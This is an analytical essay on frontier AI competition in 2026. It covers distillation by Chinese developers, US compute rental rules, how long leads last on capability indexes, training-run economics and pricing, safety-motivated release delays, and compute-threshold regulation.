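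Researchers disagree about how much of K3's ability came from distillation. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that the White House accused Moonshot of improperly using Fable 5 and Nvidia chips to build K3. Moonshot had told Chinese media that the gains came from changes to the model's design. Fable 5 came out only 37 days before K3, so its answers can hardly have affected K3's pretraining. They could have improved K3 during its last weeks of post-training, and Moonshot could have distilled earlier Claude models for longer.

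### Restrictions on distillation and chips

Developers that are behind lost some of these advantages in late 2026. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Anthropic and OpenAI have since gotten better at blocking distillation, according to people familiar with the Chinese companies (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times).

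Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but fell behind schedule partly because of these safeguards. Moonshot also slowed down and began to distil from Google's and Meta's models instead. Protecting one company's model therefore has a limited effect, because a follower can learn nearly as much from any other model of similar quality. It can also learn from open-weight models, and nobody can prevent that.

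A US rule that took effect on 19 November targets compute. Chinese developers can't legally import Nvidia's best chips, so some rent them in data centres abroad. The rule requires a licence for arrangements above roughly 750 H100s. With 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, that many chips could do

750 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.9 million seconds ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

in three months. That would be enough to pretrain Kimi K2, but K3 would take more than a year by the estimate above. The threshold therefore leaves room for experiments and modest models while making it much harder to train a new flagship abroad.

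Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents most of its training compute and prefers foreign suppliers. It expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to foreign compute, and a person familiar with the company thought Kimi K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027. A follower's backward-looking lag grows by a month for every month without improvement. If K3 was five months behind in July 2026 and Moonshot released nothing better until June 2027, the lag would reach 16 months, though smaller updates would keep it shorter.

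The rule may be less severe than that. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some existing suppliers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission and that the US government will consider each case separately. Moonshot is also looking for chips in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation will have a faster effect than the chip rule. He said blocking distillation disrupts post-training for the next updates, while the chip rule will hurt the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models. He expects the gap to widen in the near term, but thinks the chip rule could eventually make Chinese developers less dependent on foreign chips. The consultant Paul Triolo said it would become clear in 2027 whether Huawei's chips can sustain long training runs.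 Z.ai and DeepSeek already work with Huawei, so they have a head start over Moonshot.

### Less capital, or the same capital later?

Developers that are behind have matched earlier models with several times less training compute. The table gives three examples, with compute estimates mostly from Epoch AI. The first and last pairs of models are matched by ECI score, and the middle pair by CAISI's tests.

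| Follower's model | Training compute (FLOP) | Earlier model it matched | Training compute (FLOP) | Delay | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3 months | 8× |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ (pretraining) | GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 8 months | 7× |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 7 months | 86× |

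The last saving is so large mainly because Grok 4 was unusually inefficient. In the other two cases, the saving was seven- to eightfold. Waiting explains part of that saving. If software progress reduces the compute needed tenfold a year, a wait of eight months would reduce it by a factor of 4.6, and a wait of three months by 1.8. The rest could come from distillation, a more efficient developer or errors in the estimates.

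Developers that are behind spend less on each capability than the leader did, partly because better methods have become available and partly because the leader already paid for the discoveries and for the model that followers learn from.

How much trailing developers gain from the leaders depends on which estimate of the lag is right. Suppose K3 used a sixtieth of the leaders' compute and effective compute at the frontier grows 50-fold a year (fivefold from larger runs and tenfold from better methods). A six-month lag would then account for a sevenfold difference, and distillation, copied methods and Moonshot's own ideas would have to make up the remaining factor of about nine. The 11-month forward-looking lag would account for a 36-fold difference, leaving a factor of less than two to make up.

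A developer that is behind has to keep increasing its spending to avoid falling further behind. Moonshot's training compute seems to have grown about sevenfold between K2 and K3, faster than the frontier's usual fivefold a year. K3's pretraining would have cost about $15 million at the cost per FLOP that puts the largest runs of 2026 at $900 million, or $50–65 million at Magic's higher cost per FLOP. If Moonshot's runs now grow fivefold a year, it would still be behind in mid-2028, and a run then would cost about 11 times as much as K3's did, assuming chips keep improving at their recent pace.

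## What short leads do to prices, spending and rivalry

In 2026 the leading developers spent more than ever, even though short leads ought to discourage large training runs. When competitors catch up within months, the leader has little time to earn back what it spent. The leading developers also raised the price of their best models, while slightly weaker models became much cheaper.

### Who led, and for how long

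GPT-4 had the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted slightly more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks.

Those figures are for individual models, and companies have stayed ahead for longer. Between March 2025 and June 2026, Epoch AI recorded 11 new top scores, and in six of them OpenAI beat its own record. The table shows the other five, in which the lead passed from one company to another, and the next such change, in September 2026.

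| Date | New leader | ECI score | Score it beat | Time until another company led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 144.6 | 142.7 | 16 days |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 147.1 | 144.6 | 7 months |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 153.1 | 150.3 | 23 days |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 155.1 | 153.1 | 6 months |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 162.5 | 161.7 | About 3 months |
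| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 166 | 164 | Unclear |

Some of these leads may not be real. Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, but the 90% confidence interval for its score is more than six points wide.

Which model leads also depends on the test. In September, Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall and gave it a record score in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Astra scored only about as high as OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. A company that wanted a model for programming had no obvious reason to switch to Astra.

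Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra became the top two models on the ECI in November. Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first. On 4 November, Epoch AI had changed how it calculates the ECI, so the new scores aren't directly comparable with September's.

Developers can fall behind and come back. Meta was one point behind the leader in July 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, but nearly 12 points behind with Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. A year later, its Muse Spark was six points behind. xAI was within a point of the leader with Grok 4 in July 2025, then more than nine points behind with a test version of Grok 4.3 in April 2026. By September, its Grok 4.6 matched GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index, though it was still five points behind Fable 5.1. Google led twice in 2025, but in July 2026 it wasn't among the six developers with a model above 50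 on that index.

Meta and xAI could attempt a comeback because they kept building huge data centres while their models were behind. The economist Brad DeLong wrote in August 2026 that both companies, and Google, were renting chips to Anthropic that they had reserved for training their own models. A developer that is behind can therefore recover some of its costs by supplying the leader, even if it never catches up, which makes a large investment less risky than it looks.

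### What a lead has to earn

Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on a training run and expects rivals to match the model after four months. To repay the run in that time, the model has to bring in

$2 billion / 4 = $500 million a month

in extra gross profit, which is revenue minus the cost of running the model. If the lead lasts seven weeks, the figure rises to about $1.2 billion a month. If it lasts a year, $167 million is enough.

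For a company of Anthropic's size, $500 million a month is a lot but not absurd. Sacra puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at 1.72 times its compute and infrastructure expense. That expense was nearly $10 billion, so revenue was about $17 billion, or $5.7 billion a month. To cover the $500 million, Anthropic needs about $710 million a month in extra revenue if it keeps 70 cents of each extra dollar as gross profit, which is an eighth of that quarter's monthly average. If it keeps only 30 cents, it needs nearly $1.7 billion.

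A harder test also counts the research that led to the model. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable*, a study of GPT-5, estimates that the model's gross margin was about 30% and that OpenAI probably did not recover the model's development costs in the four months before a successor replaced it. Quantum Zeitgeist's *GPT-5 Margin* reports figures that seem to come from an earlier version of the study, with about $5 billion spent on research and development in the four months before launch and $3 billion of gross profit in the four months after it. That profit implies a margin of nearly 50%. At the revised margin of about 30%, the same revenue would have produced a gross profit of slightly under $2 billion.

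A repost of the study, *Inside OpenAI's unit economics* (2026), attributes GPT-5's short life to competition from Gemini 3 Pro and compares frontier models to infrastructure that quickly loses its value.

*AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, by the blogger Dubach, describes a more optimistic way of doing the accounts, in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei treats each model as a separate business. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and earns $200 million the next year, while the company spends $1 billion on its successor. The company loses $800 million that year. The year after, the successor earns $2 billion and the company spends $10 billion on the next model, for a loss of $8 billion. Both models earned twice what they cost to train, even though the company's losses grew. Dubach objects that the $10 billion model may never earn $20 billion if an open-weight model catches up within six months.

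Some customers stay after a developer loses its lead, so the extra profit can last longer than the $2 billion example and the GPT-5 study assume. Suppose a model that cost $2 billion to train earns an extra $300 million a month during a four-month lead, or $1.2 billion in total, and that this extra profit then falls by a fixed percentage each month. If it falls by 10% a month, the remaining months bring in another $2.7 billion, which raises the total to almost twice the cost of the run. If it falls by half each month, they bring in only $300 million, and the run never pays for itself. The run breaks even if the extra profit falls by about 27% a month, so keeping customers can matter more than the length of the lead.

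There is some evidence that models keep earning profit after newer ones come out. The research company FutureSearch found that OpenAI's overall margin rose because customers moved to cheaper, older models and because of deals with large companies, while margins on its frontier models didn't improve. GPT-5's users also didn't all leave OpenAI when GPT-5.2 arrived. Many presumably switched to the new model, and the GPT-5 study credits their later spending to that model.

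Customers can also provide data that improves the next model, but the company that owns the product may collect most of it. Microsoft trains its own models on tasks based on how customers use Excel and GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant, and it can do this even if those customers started with an OpenAI model.

A strong model also speeds up its developer's own research, even before release. Anthropic's models seem to be improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Epoch AI found that people working on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, added code that would normally take very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. It's hard to estimate the value of this, but a company could profit from training its best model even if it sold no access to it.

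Finally, the smaller models that a large one helps to train can save enough on inference to repay its cost.

A developer also has to consider what happens if it doesn't do the run. If it would otherwise lose half its customers to a rival, a run that only keeps its profits where they are is a good investment. Its rivals face the same choice, so all of the developers can end up spending billions to keep roughly the customers they had. That would explain why they keep doing large runs whose direct profits look doubtful.

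### The best model gets dearer, the rest get cheaper

In July 2026, four developers released strong models within eight days. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counts six developers with a model above 50 on its index, up from two in early June. Fable 5 kept first place with a score of 60, but its lead fell from four points to one.

Prices for models just below the top of the index fell by half to two-thirds in those eight days. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 and cost $1.04 for an average task, against $2.75 for Fable 5. Grok 4.5 scored 54 and cost 31 cents, less than a third of what the older GPT-5.5 cost. At a score of 51, the lowest price fell from 32 cents a task to 21.

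Standard prices didn't fall for the most expensive models. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it kept the standard price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, but cut the price of rereading stored context by 75%. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the new model still cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, because it used about 1.7 times as many output tokens. OpenAI then charged the same standard price for GPT-6 Astra, 2.5 times what it was charging for GPT-5.6 Sol.

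This premium may be worth paying when failures are expensive, even though it buys only a small gain in test scores. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* notes that Fable 5 scored only 5.7% higher than Claude Opus 4.8 for double the cost. For a buyer, the number of failed tasks may matter more than the average score. The testing company Signal65 describes the premium for Fable 5.1 as the price of avoiding the last seven failures in every hundred tasks. At that rate, a model that costs $2 more per task is worth buying when a failure costs the business more than about $29. A fault in a bank's software could cost thousands of times more than that, but a wrong answer at a simple help desk may cost less, and Signal65 recommends Z.ai's cheaper GLM-5.2 for that job.

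These are list prices, and no developer publishes its revenue by model. But Anthropic's revenue shows that many customers will pay for something better than the cheapest adequate model. Sacra reports that more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 2026, and together they supplied 74% of its revenue. The prices also seem to be well above cost. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, an online essay, estimates that a very large model with a trillion active parameters could sell for about $2 per million input tokens at a 50% gross margin, and compares that with the $5 Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.7.

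No model keeps its premium for long, partly because developers undercut their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 less than seven weeks after Fable 5. Opus 5 matched or beat Fable 5 on most tests for much less money, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

Open-weight models exert the most pressure in routine work. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported in July that the five most used models on OpenRouter, measured by weekly tokens, were Chinese open-weight models. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that such models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. One investor predicted that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries.

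Frontier developers could still receive much more than 5% of the money. If each frontier query costs 50 times as much as a cheap one, the remaining 5% of queries would bring in about 72% of the spending. But total spending would be only 7% of what it would be if every query went to a frontier model. Frontier developers could therefore keep most of the market's revenue and still be unable to pay for their next training runs. They would need customers to bring them new, harder work at least as fast as the old work moved to cheaper models.

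Microsoft is making this split within its own products. In July, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said it was moving everyday tasks in GitHub Copilot, Excel and Outlook to its own MAI models, while keeping OpenAI and Anthropic models for the most demanding work. He described the goal as delivering "saturated frontier capabilities" more cheaply, according to the Indian Express. He said the MAI models did better than frontier models in many of these uses with a fraction of the tokens. That is Microsoft's own assessment, but a model trained for a single product has an obvious advantage in that product.

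Microsoft also stores its customers' documents, instructions and other context outside the models, so it can easily switch models. If other large buyers do the same, developers will find it harder to keep customers after losing the lead.

So far, competition doesn't seem to have ruined the leaders' margins. SemiAnalysis' *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* predicted in the summer that Anthropic would use its high margins to pay for better models and extend its lead. Anthropic's revenue then fell from 2.08 to 1.72 times its compute expense between the second and third quarters, but it mostly blamed the cost of renting extra chips at short notice. That suggests demand exceeded what it could serve cheaply, which isn't the usual result of a price war. Even so, Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion over the first nine months of the year.

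### Why access spreads while the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model that accounts for much of this. They write the performance of an AI model as

**performance = f_a(f_h(investment))**

where f_h converts dollars into compute and f_a converts compute into performance. Better chips improve f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a. Either kind of progress has two effects. Each level of performance becomes cheaper to reach, which they call the access effect, and each budget buys more performance than before, which they call the performance effect.

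As an example of the access effect, they cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. To show how the two effects combine, they imagine a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual with fixed budgets. At first, none of them can build a model with a certain new capability. The large investor can after one round of progress, the company after two and the individual after three. By then the large investor has moved on to capabilities that the others can't yet reach.

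Pilz and colleagues, like the MIT team after them, expect a lead to shrink as performance approaches a ceiling, but to stay valuable where models compete directly. They add that a leader may keep its customers after losing its technical advantage, for instance by building its model into software those customers already use.

The events of 2026 mostly fit this pattern. DeepSeek and Moonshot reproduced capabilities from months earlier with much smaller runs, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which have enormous amounts of compute, set every new ECI record. Microsoft's "saturated" tasks behave like tasks near a performance ceiling, but harder work doesn't seem to be close to one. In November, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its staff's work, and none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard it expects of an employee.

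The model explains less about which large investor wins. Grok 4 had the largest known training run when it came out, yet it never led the ECI. Meta had plenty of money when Llama 4 fell almost 12 points behind. Pilz and colleagues partly allow for this, noting that a large training run also takes skilled researchers and engineers.

They also expected leaders to widen their advantage by increasing investment faster than anyone else and keeping their methods secret. Leaders have done both, but the measured lag hasn't clearly grown. One reason may be that the basic model leaves out distillation, since it assumes developers can use only models they trained themselves.

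### Hurrying, or waiting for safety

The same model implies that dangerous capabilities usually appear first at the largest developers, as they did in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses for customers. Kimi K3, one of the best models from a follower, had done much worse than the best American models in government cybersecurity tests.

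A lead gives society time to prepare before the followers catch up. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders use this time to share information with governments and build defences, such as tools that find flaws before attackers do. They warn that such defences won't work everywhere. In biology, for example, a better model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped to design.

A close rival can make it expensive for the leader to delay a release. In the $2 billion example, the developer needs to earn $500 million in each month of its four-month lead. If a rival will match the model on a fixed date, each month of extra safety testing shortens that lead by a month. A month of testing would use up more than half of a seven-week lead.

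A leader loses less by delaying a release if its rival needs the new model to catch up. A follower that relies on distillation can't start copying a model's answers until it has access to them, so a delay holds back both companies. For the same reason, a leader might offer a dangerous model only to trusted customers at first, which also gives defenders time.

Close competition in quality can also weaken the incentive to rush. When the second-best model is only one point behind, many customers won't pay much more for the best, so a month in first place is worth less. But Axios points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations that depend on frontier AI remaining scarce and lucrative. If investors treat every lost lead as a sign of decline, a developer has a strong reason to hurry even when its customers barely notice the difference.

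Rivalry hasn't prevented all delays. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability and didn't release a model of the same class to everyone until June. Mythos Preview's estimated ECI score of 161 was higher than any public model's when it was announced. OpenAI passed that score with GPT-5.5 Pro within weeks, while Anthropic was still holding back general release. OpenAI was behind when it prepared GPT-5.6, but says it put the model through its "most extensive evaluation period yet", including a preview with selected partners, before general release.

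These cases show that developers will give up some time for safety, at least when the danger is concrete, such as a model that can break into computers. The delays may still have been too short, and nobody outside these companies can tell which tests they would have done with more time. Safety also may not have been the only reason for the delays, because a company short of chips benefits from limiting access to a model that is expensive to run.

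### Rules triggered by training compute

Some governments have used training compute to decide which models need special oversight. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes the main examples. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The order also covered data centres capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

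A compute threshold has practical advantages. A developer can calculate its training compute before the run starts, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. Large runs need chips and electricity that are hard to hide. A high threshold also spares small companies and ordinary users, and puts the work on the businesses that can best afford it. If the largest investors are the first to reach dangerous capabilities, as Pilz and colleagues argue, examining the largest runs is a sensible way to find those capabilities early.

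But compute is a poor measure of a model's capability. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the European threshold, and has an ECI score of 129. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scores 149, though its pretraining took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold. The American threshold would have had the same problem. Grok 3, which scores 139, is above it, while GPT-5, which scores 150, is probably below it.

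Whether V4 Pro crosses the European threshold depends on what counts as training. Its reinforcement learning and the separate specialist models that DeepSeek trained while developing it might easily supply the missing 3%. The Act refers to the cumulative compute used for training, but Caputo thinks regulators might have to read those words very broadly to cover newer methods. No definition of training compute would capture the effect of letting a finished model think for longer. Artificial Analysis measured scores from 58 to 66 for Fable 5.1, depending only on how much effort users told it to make.

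A fixed threshold also becomes less useful over time. If software progress is tenfold a year, the compute needed for a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will fall below both thresholds within two years. As ordinary runs grow, the threshold will also cover more models that are far from the frontier. If regulators raise it to keep up with the largest runs, it will miss more of the models that reproduce last year's dangerous capabilities.

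Pilz and colleagues describe how large investors reach new capabilities first and access then spreads. A threshold can therefore help regulators find a new danger, but it can't stop others from reproducing it.

Under the European law, the Commission can designate a model because of its compute or its capabilities, and it has to update the criteria as the technology changes. Caputo worries that officials with limited staff will rely on the compute figure anyway, especially if many more companies start to produce frontier models. He recommends more transparency from developers, better-equipped regulators, and monitoring of data, inference compute and new algorithms as well as training runs.

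He was writing in early 2025, when pretraining seemed to be stalling. Large pretraining runs have probably returned since then, so a high threshold would still catch the models most likely to have new capabilities. His other concerns have become more serious, because reinforcement learning and inference now matter much more. Regulators could instead look at a developer's total compute, regardless of how it divides its chips between pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments. That would work well for OpenAI or Anthropic, but it would do little about a small company that downloads an open-weight model and trains it further for a dangerous purpose.
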